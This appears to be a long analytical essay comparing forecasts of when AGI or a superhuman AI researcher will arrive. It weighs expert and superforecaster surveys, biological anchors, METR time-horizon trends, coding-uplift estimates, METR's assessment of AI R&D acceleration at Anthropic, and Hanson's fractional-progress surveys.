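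Answers to two of LEAP's other questions suggest that its experts disagree with the AI Futures Project about how quickly AI will improve at software engineering over the next few years. LEAP's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, and that it would reach eight hours by 2030. Those answers imply that the length of task doubles roughly every three years. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at four to four and a half months. However, LEAP's experts answered the two questions separately and may not have noticed the pace their answers implied.

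The same wave repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will have become by 2040. The question used a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver on which credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. The public's answers hardly changed, but among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

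Most of this movement was towards the middle of the scale. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. But the chance of a 9 or 10, the outcomes closest to what the AI Futures Project expects, rose only from 32% to 35% among all the experts who answered each time. About three-quarters of repeat respondents stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

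### A dispute over an earlier LEAP question

In LEAP's first wave, panelists read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each as the closest match. The average expert said 23% for "rapid", which the Institute reported as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

A reader objected that panelists had only been asked which of the three scenarios was the best match. Someone who expected almost no progress would still have to forecast votes for "slow", a scenario in which AI could already book a family's holiday and do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. The other objection was that a share of votes isn't a probability.

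Suppose Ann is certain progress will be moderate but thinks a fifth of the panel will call almost anything rapid. Ben sees a 20% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it rapid, and otherwise expects none of them to. Ann will answer 20%, even though she gives rapid progress no chance. Ben may also answer 20%, the average of his two cases.

The Institute accepted both points and now writes that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It had a good reason for the odd wording, because someone can count the votes in 2030, whereas people could argue indefinitely about whether progress had been "rapid". But the answers can't be converted into probabilities. Some panelists probably misread the question as the Institute did, and at least one superforecaster who took part has said so.

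The AGI question avoids this problem because it asked how likely a majority was, not how large the vote would be. Its 80% is therefore a probability, though of agreement about AGI rather than of AGI itself.

The economist Ezra Karger and colleagues later put three scenarios for 2030 to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, reports that the groups' answers were rather similar, though superforecasters leaned somewhat towards slower progress, and that people disagreed widely within every group. LEAP's first report found the same thing. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's uncertainty.

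### Fifty-nine AI safety leaders

The group most like the AI Futures Project answered a separate survey in February 2026. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for people who lead work on AI safety and other existential risks, asked attendees when AGI would be 50% likely, and 59 let them publish their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not it was adopted.

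The median of the 59 answers was 2033, and the middle half ran from 2031 to 2036. The latest was 2045, which was still earlier than the median dates that experts and superforecasters gave on LEAP two or three months later.

| Finished answering | Group | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | XPT superforecasters | One system that passes four tests | 2060 |
| | XPT experts | The same | 2046 |
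| February 2026 | AI safety leaders | AI that could do over 90% of 2025 jobs | 2033 |
| May 2026 | LEAP experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if they ever do before 2100 | 2050 |
| | LEAP superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

The definitions don't obviously favour an earlier date for the safety leaders. Their AGI could leave out up to a tenth of jobs, while LEAP's had to cover every desk job. But theirs also had to do most of the economy's physical work, which LEAP's didn't, and it had to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's could cost up to five times as much. One respondent said that asking only about computer jobs would have made the date one to three years earlier. So most of the 17-year gap between the safety leaders and LEAP's experts comes from differences between the people asked, though nobody can say exactly how much.

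### Dividing up the 23 years

Earlier forecasts by Kokotajlo and Lifland break the gap between 2050 and 2027 into steps. In April 2026, their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the milestone closest to LEAP's AGI, were about mid-2029 and mid-2033. In August, their medians for the easier Superhuman AI Researcher milestone were around the end of 2028 and 2030. The last step came in November, when Lifland and colleagues moved to 2027.

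| Step | Using Kokotajlo's dates | Using Lifland's dates |
|---|---|---|
| From LEAP's experts to the forecaster, on a similar milestone in spring 2026 | About 20 years | About 17 years |
| From that milestone to a Superhuman AI Researcher | About half a year | About 3 years |
| From August's forecast to November's | 1 to 2 years | About 3 years |

The division is rough because the first step includes remaining differences in definition, such as the requirement that most panelists agree. The middle step also includes whatever the two men learned between April and August, and the project's switch that summer to assuming no deliberate slowdown. Still, disagreement between people forecasting similar machines in the same season is by far the largest part in both columns.

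The size of the middle step depends on whose beliefs one uses. Kokotajlo thinks an automated researcher would soon build everything else, so for him the easier milestone accounts for only months of the gap. For someone who agrees with Tadepalli that expertise in other fields needs data that is slow to collect, it could account for decades. LEAP didn't ask its experts about a Superhuman AI Researcher in that survey. If they had expected one in 2035, most of the gap would have reflected different expectations about what happens after AI research is automated.

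No one knows how LEAP's experts would have reacted to METR's findings about Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecast in November. LEAP's next survey wave covered catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The experts shifted only slightly on Silver's scale over nine months, which suggests that they revise slowly, but METR's report surprised even people who follow the subject for a living.

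The effect of the "no slowdown" condition can't be given in years either, because neither group has published the same forecast with and without it. The condition could easily matter, though. Suppose someone gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI down, and no chance if somebody does. A one-in-six chance of a slowdown lowers the overall chance to 50%, and any higher chance of a slowdown moves the median past the end of 2027.

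Removing LEAP's own condition, that panelists agree before 2100, would move the experts' median to roughly 2057 and widen the gap by seven years. Removing both conditions would make both dates later, so the gap could grow or shrink.

### Who joins, and who listens to whom

If most of the gap comes from differences between the people asked, how they came to be in their groups may help explain it. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 has more reason to choose a career in AI safety than someone who expects it in 2090. The summit's organisers then chose whom to invite.

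A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose one in ten of the people who might join the field expects AGI by 2035, and those who do are 25 times as likely to join as the rest. Then 25 of every 34 people who join, or about 74%, will expect AGI by 2035, even if nobody changes their mind. In the summit survey, 73% of respondents expected it by then. If early believers were only five times as likely to join, the figure would be 36%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the survey's 73%.

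Selection explains why a group holds an opinion, but the opinion may still be right. It is also a poor fit for Kokotajlo and Lifland, since both started with dates decades later than the ones they hold now. They changed their minds because of either the evidence or their friends' influence.

No group is a random sample of informed people, and defenders of early dates can reply that experts are self-selected too. Someone who thought AI was a dead end would be unlikely to have spent a career on it. Superforecasters earned the title on short-range questions, where assuming that little will change often works. Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts did. Academic surveys miss researchers who have joined AI companies and stopped publishing.

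This selection is stronger in some groups than in others. If professions sorted people by how soon they expected powerful AI, LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers should disagree with one another. *Introducing LEAP* reports 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, of which 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. People's dates seem to have little to do with their profession, but much more to do with whether they chose to work on AI safety, since that choice partly depends on thinking the danger is close. Agreement among safety leaders should therefore count for less than agreement among economists or computer scientists.

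Agreement also counts for less when people have learned from each other. If the errors of any two people in a group of *n* have a correlation of *r*, the group's average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, the 59 safety leaders are worth about two independent people. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about nine. Nobody has measured the true figure, but people who read the same few blogs and attend the same conference can't be close to zero.

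By the same formula, LEAP's 300-odd experts would also be equivalent to about two independent forecasters at a correlation of 0.5, and about ten at 0.1, so having five times as many respondents gives the panel hardly any advantage. Recruiting experts who make different mistakes would help more. LEAP recruits from several professions, which ought to lower the correlation, but the professions' similar forecasts could mean that they all rely on much the same public information.

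Superforecasters also influence each other. Hadshar suggests they may be less prone to groupthink than AI specialists, but during the tournament the spread of their dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the few AI specialists grew by 35%. The superforecasters' teams may have converged because someone made a good argument, or because reciprocal scoring rewarded them for agreeing. Several teams also gave other people's opinions as reasons for their forecasts, including the view that Metaculus is too optimistic about AI.

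## The arguments for dates within decades or years

Forecasters who talk each other into early dates may still be right, so their arguments need to be checked on their own merits. Four arguments have had the most influence. The oldest, Cotra's "biological anchors" of 2020, puts transformative AI around the middle of the century. Two others extrapolate recent trends in the length of tasks AI can complete and in how much it speeds up programmers, and they imply an Automated Coder within a few years. The newest starts from evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, and it implies a Superhuman AI Researcher as early as 2027. These dates leave out most of the delay that adoption and physical work might add.

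### Biological anchors

Cotra wrote her report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so she used it to estimate how much computation training a machine that could transform the economy would take. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| A machine that computes about as much as a human brain could, with the right training, do what people do | Machines may need far more computation than brains for the same work, or far less |
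| Facts about childhood, evolution and existing neural networks show roughly how much computation the training takes | These facts give answers that differ by a factor of 10¹⁷ |
| Cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets will put that much computation within reach by about 2050 | Forecasters can badly misjudge how fast each of these improves |

If all three premises hold, transformative AI is about 50% likely by 2050.

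A common estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. A person turns thirty after about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes roughly 10²⁴ operations, which is Cotra's low anchor. For her high anchor, she treated evolution as the training process and added up the activity of every nervous system since animals first had neurons, which came to about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most of the weight to figures in between, which she based on how much data artificial neural networks need as they grow.

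If chips, algorithms and budgets together multiply the affordable amount of computation by ten every three years, switching from the low anchor to the high one moves the date back by 51 years, because the two are seventeen factors of ten apart. Cotra's forecast of 2050 therefore depends heavily on how she weighted the anchors, which she could only do by judgement.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the brain may be no guide at all, because evolution and engineers solve problems so differently that the computation one needs reveals very little about what the other needs. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person using a minute fraction of a brain's computation. GPT-4 also counts against the low anchor, because it used more computation than the anchor calls for and didn't transform the economy. Outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some twenty times a human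 upbringing. This hardly damages Cotra's forecast, since she had given that anchor little weight, but it does show that matching a biological benchmark doesn't guarantee transformative AI.

Her largest known error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve, which had nothing to do with brains. She assumed that efficiency would grow 30% a year, which multiplies it by less than 4 over five years. The true rate was about 200% a year, which multiplies it by about 243 over the same period. Forecasters have since mostly stopped basing their dates on the brain, because AI now does enough useful work for them to extrapolate from its past performance.

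### Time horizons

The best-known record of this kind is METR's chart of time horizons.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| The length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time doubles every four to seven months | The tasks are ones that a computer can mark, and METR has too few long ones to measure the best models |
| The doubling will continue at about that pace | The trend may slow when a technique runs out, or speed up as AI helps to build AI |
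| AI that completes year-long tasks could replace a company's programmers | Nobody knows what length is enough, or whether any length is |

Extrapolating METR's time horizons gives an Automated Coder between about 2029 and 2031. In May 2026 the best 80% horizon on METR's chart was 3.1 hours. If an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one work-year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 645-fold, which is about 9.3 doublings. This would take 37 months at four months per doubling, or 65 months at seven.

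| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.7 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | End of 2029 | Autumn 2032 |

The requirement is the most obviously arbitrary number here, but tripling it from one year to three adds only about six months at the faster pace. Switching to the slower pace adds more than two years.

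Seven months is roughly the average since 2019, and four months is a recent estimate, so the choice between them depends on whether the faster pace will last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration in four measures and found strong evidence of it in three, including METR's 50% horizon. Two straight lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a single jump and then progress two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate.

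If the faster pace comes from one technique, it may end once companies have made most of the gains that technique allows. If the horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2027 and every seven months after that, it would reach one work-year in mid-2030, a year later than if the faster pace had continued.

The measured horizon also depends on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures are 3.4 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the faster pace. METR's upper limit for the 50% horizon was over 20 hours, which it attributed to noise from having so little data. The problem has grown since then, because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable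 with its present tasks, and that is the range into which forecasters most want to extend the chart.

The AI Futures Project, which built its forecasts on this method, now concedes that it has huge weaknesses. One is that there may be no finite horizon at which an AI becomes an Automated Coder. An AI might finish 80% of year-long projects and still be unable to do some small, essential part of the job.

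### The critique of the *AI 2027* model

The trend could also accelerate. Going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks may take fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. The model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Starting from 3.1 hours, with a first doubling of four months, such a curve reaches one work-year in about 25 months, in mid-2028, instead of the 37 months it would take if every doubling took four months.

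If the doubling times continue as 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. On this curve, the horizon therefore becomes infinite in September 2029.

In June 2025, a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, criticized the accelerating curve in a long essay, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal objected that the starting horizon, the forecast's main measurement, hardly affected the result. If today's AI had a horizon a thousand times shorter, the horizon would have to double ten more times. That would add 40 months if every doubling took four months, but only about 10 on the accelerating curve. titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data poorly, and that a graph the team had circulated didn't show the model's actual output.

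Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, which helped move his own median later that summer. But he defended the accelerating curve, arguing that an AI that can do any task a person can, however long, has an infinite horizon by definition, so the curve must rise steeply at some point if such an AI ever arrives. He also answered titotal's broader complaint that people were making serious decisions based on a shaky model. He said that people have to plan around some date, and that ignoring the possibility of early AI is also a gamble.

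Lifland is right about planning, but titotal has the stronger argument about the curve. The horizon must eventually become infinite, but that doesn't mean the acceleration has started. The trend could stay steady for a decade and shoot up only at the end.

### Coding uplift

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred a method that avoids horizons. It starts from coding uplift, and the figures here are Kokotajlo's.

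| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| AI makes programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast | Estimates run from almost no gain to fourfold, and the high ones come from employees' own reports |
| The gain doubles every five months | This figure also leans on employees' reports |
| AI that made programmers 20 times as fast would be an Automated Coder | The last tasks that people still do may be the hardest to automate |

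An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help, so the method tracks the amount above 1. For uplift to rise from 2 to 20, that amount has to grow from 1 to 19. That is about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), which take 21 months at five months each. This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

Kokotajlo also saw reasons for a faster pace. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. Part of the rise came from one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months, and he settled on five months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

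| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift needed | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | September 2028 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

With typical settings, the group's full model implies the requirement of 32 shown in the table. The 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound for present uplift. The method's main attraction is that even this low start delays the date by only two years.

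The third premise is easier to assess in a simplified case where AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. An uplift of 2 then means people still do half the work, and an uplift of 20 means they do a twentieth. For the uplift to keep doubling, AI has to take over the tasks it has so far been worst at, and it may not do so at the same pace.

If employees always claim twice the gain they really get, the estimate of growth is still right, because the true gain doubles as often as the claimed one. The date is wrong by only one doubling, or five months. But if people exaggerate more as the excitement grows, the estimate of growth will be too high.

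METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. They estimated that the tools had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. The gain, meaning the amount above 1, doubled about every seven months in the first year, but at the rate expected for the second year it would take about twenty months to double. Kokotajlo's calculation gives a date of early 2029 with the first rate and late 2033 with the second. The comparison is rough because the value of someone's work differs from coding speed. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, and METR expects claims about speed to overstate gains in value.

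A controlled experiment would be better evidence, but METR (2026) reported in February that its own had become hard to interpret. Many developers now refuse to take part because they would have to do some of the tasks without AI, and those developers are probably the ones AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

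Counting code also has problems. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put that figure into several standard economic models, and each implied that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output. This estimate assumes that code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

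### METR's investigation of Anthropic

An engineer who types twice as fast doesn't necessarily produce better AI twice as soon. The fourth argument is based on the pace of AI progress.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it did before October 2025 | The public evidence comes from tests that are easy to mark, and one unusually large training run may explain part of the rise |
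| AI causes most of the acceleration | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for this |
| Better AI will speed up research further | Discoveries get harder to make, and research may run short of computing power or data |

If all this is right, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 or soon after.

The evidence for the first two premises comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power, staffing and models that it hadn't released. METR took no payment but accepted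 free use of Anthropic's AI.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence it saw, METR also judged that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

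The acceleration is clearest in models that the public can't use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which didn't include the newest models, was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR was confident that the acceleration wasn't simply the result of Anthropic increasing its training computation faster than before. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it has lasted. METR guessed that AI now causes perhaps 80% of it, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

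Outsiders can see only part of the case for that 80%. The timing fits, since the pace picked up around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers told METR that they now try many more ideas, and that most of the gain still comes from AI assisting people, with early signs of AI doing research alone. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated their speed-up at about 12 times on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

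The rest of the evidence is secret. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes would show competitors how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely too much on its judgement, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole. Because METR is independent, its 80% figure is more credible than a company's claim, but it is still a guess, and outsiders can't examine the main evidence for it.

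### What critics dispute

Toby Ord reads the same scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a single jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he finds progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI accounted for 80% of that acceleration, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3. That is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026, so METR's report would hardly have been a surprise.

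Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores are just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Ord has refuted METR, but it doesn't challenge Ord's reading of the public data.

In METR's own checks, the estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the statistical method and the choice of tests and models, Bot Mutiny reports, though Rodriguez describes almost every version as coming out near 2. Including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. Anthropic may have been partly catching up with its rivals, or its models may do worse on tests than in real use because the company tunes them less for tests. The first explanation would make the finding much less important for forecasts of the whole field.

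METR also warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. If the normal pace was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the 1.9 figure falls to about 1.6. Tadepalli suspects that more computing power for experiments caused some of the acceleration. This matters for the second premise because METR confidently ruled out only the computing power used for training as a cause.

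Test scores could overstate AI's progress, because AI may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to mark. They could also understate it, since scores on mathematics tests haven't started rising much faster even as AI has begun to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company reaches it when it observes or expects two years of progress in one year, measured against the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly causes a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. In September the company estimated a factor of at least 1.5 but found no sustained doubling.

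METR reviewed the August report as well, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the line. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), figures in the private version of the risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97. Even so, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the line by then.

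The September finding and METR's November estimate differ less than they seem to. METR's estimate was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could be above or below 2. METR could also include models that Anthropic finished after its September assessment.

On 9 November Anthropic published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day Anthropic told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the one to investors concerns where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders can learn little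 from the decision.

### From twice as fast to fully automated

A doubling of the pace of AI progress implies a far larger change in how much research AI does. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI improves through both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so if only the algorithms have sped up, they must have sped up by more than a factor of 2 to double the total. If algorithms supplied half of past progress, they would now have to advance 3 times as fast. If they supplied two-thirds, they would have to advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for an algorithmic speedup of 2 to 3 times.

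Better algorithms in turn take both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally, so that

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment computing).

If computing power is fixed, making discoveries 3 times as fast takes 9 times the labour, and making them twice as fast takes 4 times. Because the easiest discoveries come first, keeping up the faster pace for months takes even more labour. She estimates roughly 10 times as much, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day.

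The result is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but this is weak confirmation, because METR gave those reports little weight and Cotra chose the square root for simplicity. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the same tripling would take only about 5 times the labour. By Cotra's reasoning, anyone who does not believe that AI makes researchers ten times as productive also has a reason to doubt that it has doubled progress.

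Forecasts for the years after 2027 differ most on the third premise. Rodriguez describes what would happen if the speed-up kept climbing, so that two years' progress took a year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Those four steps would produce eight years' progress in less than two years. The intervals keep shrinking, as in the mathematics titotal objected to, but here there is at least a mechanism that might shrink them.

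Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Suppose AI that is twice as good does twice as much research. If the next improvement of the same size takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it arrives in three-quarters of the time and progress accelerates. If it takes 2.5 times as much, it arrives more slowly than the last and progress slows. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would hold Anthropic back in the next twelve months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, which Zvi regrets.

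Lifland and colleagues tried to include the feedback in a forecast. Their existing model generates many possible futures, and they kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in these futures was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a factor of 1.2 for May, because the acceleration then had to grow more gradually. Neither result deserves much trust, because very few of the futures met the first condition, so the forecast relies on extreme cases from a model that had just failed.

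A simpler calculation by the same group is more persuasive because it leaves out the feedback. It extends the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line and gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, even if progress does not accelerate further. This still requires knowing how good AI's research taste is now. In August Halstead cited preliminary results from the company P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but those tests, too, used only tasks with checkable answers.

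## The arguments for a century or more

Robin Hanson also extrapolates from past progress, but he gets a date centuries away because he measures progress by asking experts how far their fields have come. Others who expect a long wait argue that today's methods lack something essential, that workplaces change slowly, or that companies can't keep adding computing power at the present rate. Those arguments have more support than Hanson's, but few of the people who make them now think capable machines are a century away.

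### Asking how far each field has come

Hanson worked on AI at Lockheed and then at NASA from 1985 to 1993. The demonstration that impressed him most at a 2012 conference was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of those sentences true. Hanson (2012) guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that in the areas he knew best, AI had come 5–10% of the way to human level in twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

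| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Experts can judge what fraction of the way their field has come | People learn how hard a problem is only as they solve parts of it |
| Progress will continue at the same average pace | Two-thirds of researchers in a larger survey said their field was speeding up |
| AI reaches human level when a typical field does | One general method may move many fields forward at once |

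If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance to human level in 20 years and keeps that pace, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years. At 10%, that is 200 years, of which 180 remained in 2012. At 5%, it is 400 years, of which 380 remained, so the field would reach human level in 2392. Hanson concluded only that there was probably at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries.

Until 2017 he kept asking the question of experts he met at conferences, workshops and private events. He asked about each field as people had understood it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could count only the areas that had since gone well. These are twelve of the answers.

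| Field and expert | Year of answer | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (Melanie Mitchell) | 2012 | 5% | Steady |
| Knowledge representation (Murray Shanahan) | 2012 | 10% | Steady |
| Computer-assisted training (Wendy Hall) | 2013 | Under 1% | Not given |
| Language (Claire Cardie) | 2013 | 20% | Not given |
| Constraint solving (Boi Faltings) | 2013 | Already past human level | Not given |
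| Robotic grasping (Aaron Dollar) | 2014 | Under 1% | Speeding up |
| Early vision in humans (Timothy Meese) | 2014 | 5% | Slowing down |
| Constraint reasoning (Francesca Rossi) | 2015 | 10% | Slowing down |
| Big data analysis (David Kelley) | 2015 | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| Language (Henry Kautz) | 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| Robotics (Jeff Legault) | 2016 | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
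| Explanations people can follow (Thore Husfeldt) | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not given |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates each of the roughly fifteen answers and finds a median wait of 372 years from 2020, which again gives 2392. But the sample is tiny, and the experts don't seem to have been measuring the same thing. Faltings thought programs for solving constraint problems had passed human level two decades earlier, while Rossi thought a field with almost the same name had come a tenth of the way to human level. Only one expert reported acceleration before July 2015, but all three who commented on pace after that did, which fits the spread of deep learning in those years.

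In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers nearly the same question, but let them answer for however long they had worked in their field. The resulting timeline was a tenth as long.

| Who answered | Answers | Median wait from 2020 | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| 20 years or more in the field | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
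| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |

Hanson suggested that the difference came from experience, since he had asked only people with at least twenty years in a field. That explains part of it, but the veterans in the 2016 survey, of whom there were only eight, still expected a much shorter wait than his did.

Accelerating progress would produce this pattern. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance to human level in fifteen years and another 10% in the next five. Someone who has worked in it for all twenty years has seen 15% covered, and at that average pace the rest would take about 113 years. Someone who arrived five years ago has seen 10% covered in that time, and at that pace the rest would take about 43 years. AI Impacts acknowledges that newcomers may also overrate the progress made since they arrived. When it repeated the question in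 2023, the answers put the median field 19 years from human level.

The date depends enormously on the assumption of a constant pace. If the pace doubles every *d* years, and the field covered 5% between 1992 and 2012, then *t* years after 1992 it has covered

5% × (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1) / (2^(20/*d*) − 1).

| Pace of progress | Year the field reaches 100% |
|---|---|
| Constant | 2392 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 2080 |
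| Doubles every 10 years | 2051 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 2033 |

An expert who was exactly right about the 5% could therefore have been 360 years wrong about the date.

A constant pace is also hard to reconcile with the growth in computing power that produced the progress. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before 2012. If it kept growing at that rate for another 372 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10⁵⁶. Cotra's high anchor, which covers all of animal evolution, is only about 10¹⁶ times the computation used to train GPT-4. This objection doesn't apply if AI mainly lacks insight and computing power matters little, but then the record of a period when computing power grew so quickly is also a poor guide.

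Hanson has a better defence in *The AI Progress Paradox*, which argues that the full size of some problems, such as self-driving cars and AGI, becomes clear only gradually, so each success also raises the estimate of the work that remains. Researchers who think they are halfway to a solution may find they are only a quarter of the way there. This is a reason to distrust short extrapolations as well as long ones.

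Still, the estimates of progress in language now look far too low. At Kautz's rate of 10% every twenty years, computers would reach human level in language around 2196. The models of 2026 may still fall short of that level, but it is hard to believe that they will take another 170 years to reach it.

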